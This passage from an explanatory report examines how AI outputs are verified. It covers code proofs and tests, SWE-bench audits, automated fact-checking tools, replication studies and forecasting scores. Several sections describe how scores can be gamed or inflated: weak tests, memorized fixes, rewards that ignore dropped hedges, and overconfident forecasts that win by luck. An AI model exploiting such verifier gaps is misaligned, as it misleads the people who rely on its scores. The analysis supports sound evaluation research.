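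A proof can show that code is correct for every possible input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed its test suite and then produced such a proof for the new code. But "correct" here means only that the code meets its specification. A natural specification for compression software is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that compresses nothing and leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification.

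Developers mostly rely on tests to check everyday software, but tests can miss errors. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, a model receives a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). Tests from the project's own fix determine whether the patch passes. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three AI systems on the benchmark's 500 human-screened tasks. Of the patches counted as correct, 7.8% failed the project's full test suite, only part of which the benchmark had run. The researchers estimated that weak tests had raised the systems' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

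Tests also reject good work. In early 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the same 500 tasks, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59% of the 138 had serious flaws, such as tests that required a detail the task description never mentioned. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the rate for all 500 must be lower. A model can still score well on flawed tasks if its training data included the original fix, so the highest scores may partly reflect memorization.

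In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether code that passes a project's tests is good enough to use. It gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of the patches it reviewed could be added to the project unchanged. Typical problems were missing tests, thin documentation and poor code quality. Eighteen tasks are too few to give a precise rate, and the model is now old.

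METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate for this inconsistency. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The result shows that a test score can be a poor estimate of how much finished work an AI system produces, but not that half of the patches were wrong or that today's models would do as badly.

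Tests rarely cover three things that maintainers and users care about:

- **Security:** tests usually confirm that a program does what it should, while an attacker looks for anything it will do that it shouldn't. A login page can admit every valid user in the tests and also admit someone who types a database command into the name field.
- **Maintainability:** a patch that copies the same fifty lines into six files may work perfectly today, but the next person to fix a bug there has to find all six copies.
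- **Fitness for purpose:** a program can calculate a delivery charge exactly as its description requires when the customer needed the charge to include tax.

Developers can narrow all of these gaps by spending more money. They can write more tests, hire attackers to probe the software, or pay maintainers to review it, but each of these checks is slower and more expensive than running a test suite.

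### Limits that no checker can remove

Other limits would remain even with perfect specifications and unlimited computing power. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if H predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if H predicted that it would stop. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Henry Rice later extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

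No verifier can therefore give the right verdict for every program and specification. Developers can largely avoid this problem by requiring a proof of correctness with each program, just as a client can ask for two primes along with their product. The Lean version of zlib comes with such a proof. Requiring a proof rules out some correct programs but never lets through an incorrect one.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical English faithfully is even harder, because resolving its ambiguities can require solving problems harder than the halting problem. Their result, too, concerns a method that must work on every text, whereas a mathematician who finds one ambiguous sentence can ask its author what it means.

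Proof checkers have a second permanent limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some statements independent, meaning that nobody can prove or refute them from those axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers (all the points on a line) than whole numbers, although both are infinite. The hypothesis is that no set has a size between the two. Gödel showed that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it, provided in both cases that the axioms are consistent. A checker using those axioms will therefore never accept a proof of the hypothesis or of its negation.

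A statement that is independent of the axioms may still be true or false. For example, a program could list every consequence of the usual axioms and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but another of Gödel's theorems shows that nobody can prove this from the axioms. Hardly anyone concludes that there is no fact about whether it stops.

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. Gödel thought it did, because he believed the axioms incompletely describe a single realm of sets. He argued that mathematicians should look for further axioms and judge them partly by how much they explain elsewhere. The search has not produced agreement. Hugh Woodin, one of its leading figures, first favoured axioms that make the hypothesis false and later favoured ones that make it true.

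The logician Joel David Hamkins argues instead that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others. Cohen's method lets mathematicians move between the two kinds, and they have studied both in detail. Hamkins therefore expects them to reject any new axiom that settles the hypothesis, because accepting it would mean dismissing as illusory a kind of mathematics they know well. A defender of Gödel can reply that a description can be consistent without being true, as with geometries that don't match physical space. A proof checker can't decide between the two views, because it takes its axioms as given.

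## Recorded facts and research findings

To check a claim about when a painter was born or how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a person or program has to compare it with a record, such as a parish register, an encyclopedia or a news report, because calculation can't settle it. The check can be no more reliable than the record. Looking something up now takes very little effort, but it often establishes only that somebody reported it. Finding out whether a research result is true can take years of laboratory work.

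### Checking a short biography

AI systems often mix true and false statements in one answer, so a checking program has to take the answer apart before marking it. Suppose a model writes this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the chemistry prize in 1912. She taught her daughter Irène to play chess. Her courage should inspire us all.

The program works in five steps:

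1. **Split the text into single claims.** The sentence about prizes contains two claims, since she could have won one prize without the other. The sentence about courage contains none that a source could settle.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** "She taught her daughter Irène to play chess" becomes "Marie Curie taught her daughter Irène to play chess", because a search engine can't tell who "she" is.
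3. **Retrieve sources.** The program sends each claim to a search engine, or looks for relevant passages in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. **Judge support.** A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The simplest score is the share of claims that the sources support.

| Claim | What the sources show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
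| Curie was born in Warsaw | Warsaw | Supported |
| Curie was born in 1867 | 1867 | Supported |
| Curie shared the 1903 physics prize | Shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Supported |
| Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912 | She won it in 1911 | Contradicted |
| Curie taught Irène to play chess | Suppose the search finds nothing | Inconclusive |

The biography scores 3/5, or 60%. The chess claim may well be true, but it lowers the score as much as the wrong date does.

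### What automatic checking costs and misses

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to biographies of 183 people. The researchers asked three AI systems for a biography of each person and paid freelancers to compare every claim with Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. When two freelancers checked the same text, they agreed on 88–96% of the claims. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims, and a much smaller share when the person was obscure. Marking whole sentences would have been too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

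The same researchers built programs to replace the freelancers. For each AI system, the best program came within two percentage points of the human score, but an average can be right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT classified single claims more accurately than a smaller model did, yet it gave its own biographies a score of 65% when the human score was 58%, because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. That is good enough for ranking AI systems, but accuracy on single claims matters more in training, because each answer is rewarded separately.

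*Long-form factuality in large language models*, published in 2024 by a team led by Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE, a program that checks claims by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. SAFE's ratings matched those of Min and colleagues' freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The team re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the program correct in 76 of them. Checking a response with SAFE cost $0.19. The comparison slightly favored SAFE, because the freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia while the program could search the whole web, and because SAFE's own developers judged the disagreements.

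Both programs treat everything in a text as a claim to check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into several overlapping claims, so one fact counted more than once. The paper's program, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state that a source could confirm, and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

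VeriScore also gives a rough measure of how much of a model's writing can be checked this way. Song and colleagues counted the checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to different kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Checkable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Requests that users had sent to ChatGPT | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations of how things work | 1.71 |
| Questions about history | 1.90 |
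| Biographies | 2.08 |

In the stories, at least 97% of the sentences contained no checkable claim. For the requests from ChatGPT users, the figure implies only that at least 8% of sentences contained none. But sentences with any claims tend to have more than one, and if they averaged two, more than half of all sentences would have had none.

Human annotators checked 320 claims selected by VeriScore against Google results and found that 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score usually means that the search found too little evidence, and much less often that it found an error.

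The scoring rule matters too, because a model can get 100% by writing one safe sentence. VeriScore therefore combines precision (P), the share of claims that are supported, with recall (R), the number of supported claims divided by a typical number K, up to a maximum of 1:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set to 6, the Curie biography has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 3/6, so it scores 0.55. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this rule favours long answers, even when the user wanted a short one. Developers who train models on such scores have to choose which of the two faults to encourage.

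The basic method is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking. Newer programs are mostly designed to reduce the work involved. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by subject and skips the search for a group if the checking model is highly confident about every claim in it. It runs far fewer searches than there are claims, but it may never search for evidence on a misconception that the model holds with high confidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual elements within each sentence instead of splitting the text into claims, because the results of splitting depend on how finely it is done, and finer checking takes more time and computing power.

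### Short-answer tests in 2026

A response to a short question with one known answer can be checked without splitting it into separate claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, each written to have a single, indisputable answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that many did not. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They compared the answer key with further sources and dropped 145 of these, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed too much.

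They also had to decide how close a number must be to count as correct. The answer key gave 8,282 UN Volunteers serving in 2019, and the old marking rule rejected a model's answer of 8,333. The new rule accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. That range seems sensible, but choosing it required a judgment about the question's purpose, which no source could supply.

The best model that Haas and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55% of the final 1,000 questions correctly from memory. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 72% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Models with search already answered almost all the questions correctly in 2025, so the test measures how well a model answers from memory.

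Scores also depend on whether a model guesses when it is unsure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page records that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong guesses carried no penalty, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores now measure knowledge better, but they no longer give a model credit for declining when it doesn't know the answer.

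Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder test from October 2026, measures both. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Artificial Analysis reports that, of the questions Gemini didn't get right, it answered 11% wrongly and the rest partially or not at all. Together, these figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Which of the two is more truthful depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked.

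People who write such tests deliberately avoid difficult records. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions limited to facts that don't change, such as who was US president in 1995, with short answers that Wikipedia supports. A high score on these questions is weak evidence about claims that are poorly recorded.

### When looking it up fails

The record is sometimes wrong. Among 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined closely, one repeated a Wikipedia sentence saying that a film had won its director several awards, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one award. A checker that retrieved the sentence but not the table would have marked the claim as supported.

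Conflicting sources are harder to count because the number found depends on how thoroughly someone looks. Song and colleagues' annotators, who saw at most ten search results per claim, found conflicting evidence for only 7 of 320 claims. Haas and colleagues found many more conflicts, perhaps because they were looking for them and used several AI systems with search as well as the original references.

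Facts that have changed recently cause different mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A checker that relies on an outdated page will accept an outdated answer. Giving each claim a date and a place helps with both problems, provided the pages the checker retrieves also include them.

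A missing record is sometimes good evidence that a claim is false. An AI system wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but Wikipedia's article on Faye doesn't mention the film and its article on the film doesn't mention Faye. Since articles about films usually list the cast, Min and colleagues could reasonably treat this as an error. They also counted as an error a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, because his article doesn't mention any gifts. The missing record is much weaker evidence in this case, since people often give to charity without anyone writing it down.

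Other claims are too vague to look up, or contain one important word that is. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm the title and the reputation, but the claim is that the title strengthened the reputation. Splitting the sentence into two checkable facts would leave out that link, which most needs checking.

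A text can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that correctly describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it. A more harmful example would be an article reporting that a surgeon's patients die twice as often as her colleagues' patients, without mentioning that she takes the most dangerous cases. Each claim would pass the check. A checker would have to know what a reader is likely to conclude, and what else that reader needs to know, to catch the omission.

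### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers faced these problems long before AI developers did. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that the methods of American fact-checkers could not support their verdicts. The checkers chose statements without a sampling rule, treated a statement with several parts as a single fact, and rated predictions before anyone could know the outcome. Uscinski and Butler thought these habits rested on a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous, so anyone who disputes them must be lying.

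A politician might say that crime rose by 10% because the mayor cut the police budget. If crime did rise by 10% but the cause is disputed, one checker may call the statement half true and another may call it misleading. Programs that split claims into parts also have to combine the verdicts on those parts, and they usually give each part equal weight.

Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that fact-checking organisations reached very similar verdicts when they examined the same claims, which would be surprising if their methods were arbitrary. She also argued that a biased choice of statements makes it unfair to count which party lies more, but doesn't make any single verdict wrong. Uscinski answered that checkers can agree and still be mistaken. He is right, particularly if they share political assumptions or rely on the same experts. Still, wide disagreement would have been strong evidence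 for his view, so the amount of agreement matters.

Later studies seem to conflict because they define agreement differently. Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on plain truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle of their scales, such as "half true". Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) compared 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked and, after allowing for minor differences in ratings, found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. Fact-checkers thus appear reliable at separating true from false but much less reliable at assigning degrees of truth. A trainer who uses their verdicts as ground truth would do better to keep the clear cases and discard fine distinctions between ratings.

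### From a reported finding to a true one

In 1988 a team of psychologists reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. Anyone can confirm in a minute that the paper reports this, but that doesn't show that the pen has this effect. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 1,900 people and found almost no difference.

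The claims "a study found that X" and "X is true" need different checks, but writers often replace the first with the second. A program that searches for sources will usually find the original paper, and perhaps a hundred articles repeating it, and mark "X is true" as supported. A model rewarded by such a checker gets no extra reward for keeping the words "a study found", even when its sentence would be false without them.

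Replication projects give some idea of how often the stronger claim holds. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments, and in 2018 they did the same for 13 of 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

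A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was false. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the psychology replications differed from the originals in ways that could have changed the result, and that some true findings would fail to replicate by chance alone. The Open Science Collaboration replied that the same data also supported less optimistic readings. Both sides could make a reasonable case because a single replication is a noisy check. Settling one finding may take many laboratories, as it did with the pen study.

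Researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its main results in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years and about $2 million, they had completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. That is roughly $40,000 per experiment, and at that rate the million checks that a training run might easily use would cost $40 billion. No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough for the researchers to repeat it without asking the original authors, who gave little or no help about a third of the time. For findings that had originally been positive, the typical effect was 85% smaller when the experiment was repeated.

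### The same data, different conclusions

Repeating an experiment also may not settle a question, because people can disagree about what the data show. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher.

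Much of this came from decisions that reasonable people make differently. Defenders may get more red cards than strikers, for instance, so an analyst has to decide whether to compare only players in the same position. The teams chose 21 different combinations of such factors. They were to some extent answering different questions, since "more likely" can mean more likely overall or more likely among otherwise similar players. A more exact question would probably have brought some of the answers closer together.

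Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) found less agreement on a harder question when they asked 73 teams to use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, of which 25% showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive one, and the rest no clear effect. All the analytical decisions that Breznau and colleagues could identify explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

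Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 reply that nearly all the estimates were very small. On that reading, the teams mostly agreed that any effect was slight, and differed over whether it was positive or negative. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the study as proof that data can show anything. But a verifier that has to return "supported" or "unsupported" still faces much the same difficulty, because the teams drew opposite conclusions. A verifier that required the size of the effect, with a margin of error, would do better.

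### What AI search makes cheaper

AI has made every reading step in checking claims cheaper. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to have large commercial models check 400 responses, or about $2.60 each. They then trained small open models to do the same work, and these could extract the claims from a response in about 36 seconds on a single graphics processor. A program can also open a cited paper and check whether it reports what the citation attributes to it, a tedious step that people often skip.

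Reanalysis is also getting easier. An AI agent could now run several hundred defensible analyses of the red-card data, whereas each of the 29 teams submitted one. This would show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but not which choices are best.

Search helps much less with checking claims about the physical world, because it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Tumours in mice take weeks to grow, cell lines have to be obtained, and a psychology experiment needs participants to attend in person. Better planning can avoid wasted experiments, and robots may make some of the work cheaper.

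Missing records fall somewhere in between. If a parish register exists but nobody has scanned it, one person can travel to the church and photograph it, and later checks will take almost no effort. Details left out of a cancer paper may survive in an old notebook or in the memory of someone who has left the laboratory. If they don't, nobody can repeat that exact experiment, although a new one can still test the general claim behind it.

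## Predictions with a resolution date

Next month's gasoline price can't be looked up yet, but it will be on record soon after the month ends. In early 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked what the average US price of regular gasoline would be in April. It later settled the question at $4.103 a gallon, using the government's energy statistics. The main difficulty in checking a prediction like this is having to wait for the date, after which it takes no more effort than looking up any other recent fact.

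A forecasting question needs a deadline and a resolution rule, which states in advance what counts as a "yes" and which source will be used to decide. Forecasters give a probability. After the deadline, somebody applies the rule, and a formula scores the probability against the outcome. On a prediction market, people instead trade shares that pay 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a price of 70 cents implies a probability of 70%, because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

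### Why an honest probability scores best

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it rains, so the score has to depend on the probability. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose the real chance of rain is 70% and three forecasters state 50%, 70% and 95%:

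| Forecast | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.27 | −0.93 |

The forecaster who says 95% gets the best score whenever it rains, but the worst on average. This holds generally. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the Brier score they should expect is:

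q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating the honest probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the log score is another. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% is not a proper scoring rule, because it gives 70% and 95% the same mark and so doesn't penalize exaggeration.

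The two proper scores differ most on extreme forecasts. If someone states 0% and the event happens, the Brier score is 1, but the log score is minus infinity. The Brier score is easier to train on because no single outcome can dominate the total. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that it barely rewards skill on rare events. If a disaster's real chance is 0.1%, stating 1% instead raises the average Brier score by less than 0.0001.

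### How many outcomes it takes

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, because any other probability is compatible with either result. In the example above, the exaggerated forecast scores better than the honest one seven times out of ten.

Telling two forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose every event has an even chance of happening. One forecaster always states 50%, and the other is always off by ten percentage points. By the formula above, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.1², or 0.01, on average. On any one question, the second forecaster does either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse than the first, so luck contributes about ten times as much as skill. Over 400 questions, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.005, so the gap of 0.01 reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. Even then, only about half of such comparisons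 would detect the gap. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 800 questions. If the second forecaster is off by only five points, both question counts quadruple.

Those figures assume that the outcomes are independent. A hundred questions that all depend on who wins one election provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

Real tournaments often have too few questions to show which forecasters are better. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.37-point deficit to a 4.87-point lead. With the same variation across questions, it would have taken more than 800 questions to distinguish a lead of that size from zero.

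For training, this means that a verifier can be right about every event and still give a very noisy reward for each forecast.

### Models trained on resolved questions

Trainers can ask a model to predict last year's events instead of waiting for new ones, because it has little information about anything that happened after its training data ends.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added about 100,000 that a program had generated. For each one, they chose a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it could have remembered the outcome.

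Ordinary GRPO, the training method described earlier, made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation caused this. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 90%. When the event happens, the higher forecasts score slightly better, and when it doesn't, they score worse by nine times as much. Without the division, the updates balance, because the event happens nine times as often as it doesn't, and the model stays at 90%. The division makes every update the same size, so nine upward updates outweigh one downward update and the forecasts drift towards 100%.

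Removing the division reduced the extreme forecasts to 8%, but the model began to produce gibberish and to switch between English and Chinese in mid-sentence. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this. Their best system used another method without the division and combined seven forecasts per question. They tested it on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
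|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained system | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved on the original model's forecasts, but the improvement was smaller than the trained system's remaining gap to the market. In a simulation, betting on every question still made a $52 profit on $433 staked. Nearly all the profit came from questions with a market price between 40 and 60 cents. When the price indicated high confidence, betting against the market did no better than chance.

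Another drawback of yes-or-no questions is that a model with bad reasoning will often be right by luck. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another removed those that were unclear or gave away the answer. About 52,000 remained, at a cost of roughly four cents each.

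The model had to give an answer and state its confidence, c. A Brier-style reward averages c² if c matches the chance of being right, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages only 0.01. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Stating an honest confidence is still the best strategy, because the extra point doesn't depend on the confidence stated.

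On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model, although some larger models named the right answer more often. In a separate comparison, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions hardly improved open-ended forecasts, and training on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. Yet the final model, trained on both kinds, was also better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science, which involve no forecasting.

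### Models against expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test made up only of questions that nobody can answer yet. In its first results, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, beat the best models. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

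Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024, so the two sides answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The institute itself lists the old human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

The market questions also come with a market price about ten days old, so forecasters may mostly be copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that repeating the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have scored higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Superforecasters (75.6) and Cassi's system (76.6) came closest,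 and both probably did more than copy the price, but the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 market questions.

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at nearly the same time and hides the human forecasts from the AI systems. Its newest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance, though the top four individuals were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means that the AI team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.25% less.

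### Leaked answers and lucky bets

Testing a model on past events is quick, but it is hard to keep the answers from leaking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the tester uses only questions that have already resolved, the model can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have resolved until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another could be answered this way.

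Search engines leak later information too, even when the user restricts the dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Questions written from news reports can be even more revealing. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. On four-option questions from the same source, a small language model from 2021 reached up to 80% accuracy without being given any news, compared with 25% for guessing.

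Leaked answers harm training as well as testing. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on live questions as they resolve, which means waiting for each reward.

Even without leaks, the best forecaster may not get the best score. Before a close election, a forecaster could answer fifty related questions as if one party were certain to win. That strategy does badly on average but has about an even chance of beating everyone who answered honestly, because proper scoring rewards honesty only in the average score. Developers who keep whichever model did best over one period therefore risk choosing an overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

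### When people dispute the outcome

A proper score rewards an honest probability of the *recorded* outcome. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, an event with a 99% chance of happening is recorded as a "yes" only 94% of the time, so a forecaster scores best by stating 94%. Careful organisers throw out questions they can't settle, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament. Throwing out questions is harder when money is at stake, as it is in some markets.

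In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. According to *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), the rule required a photograph or film of him in a suit between May 22 and June 30, confirmed by credible reporting. At a NATO summit in June he wore a black military-style jacket with a black shirt. Bankless reports that dozens of outlets, including the BBC and *The New York Times*, called it a suit.

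Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on questions of fact, according to DL News. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* explains that someone proposes an outcome with a deposit, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it with a deposit of their own. In the Zelenskyy suit market, the first proposal was "yes". A challenge succeeded because many voters thought it was too early to decide, so the proposer lost the deposit and the challenger received half of it. More disputes followed. After nine days the final outcome was "no", by which time people had traded $242 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. UMA had also ruled "no" on a similar outfit in May.

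Everyone could see the photographs, so more evidence would not have helped. People disagreed about what counts as a suit and whether to follow the news reports or the earlier ruling. A trader who correctly predicted both the clothes and the headlines lost money, and a model trained on this market would have learned to predict UMA's voters. A rule that relied on one named newspaper would have been much easier to apply, but traders would then have been predicting what that newspaper would print.

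### Which questions people ask

The simplest way to avoid such disputes is to ask only questions with clear answers, but such questions are unrepresentative. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates about whether the number of events in a country would rise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes benchmark questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Questions on Manifold, another prediction market, include whether the user who posted them will go to the gym that day.

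Writing questions from the news broadens the topics but not the kinds of answers. The program that Chandak and colleagues used rejected 60% of its candidate questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. They also removed questions with numerical answers. Of the remaining questions, about 45% asked for a person's name and 20% for a place. Such a filter would keep "Who will be the next prime minister?" and reject "Will the new prime minister govern well?", though voters may care more about the second. A good score on questions like the first is only indirect evidence of skill at answering questions like the second.

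### What a deadline cannot settle

Some predictions, such as forecasts about 2050, have clear deadlines but will be scored far too late to train today's models. Training on short-range questions may help, but Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to long ones.

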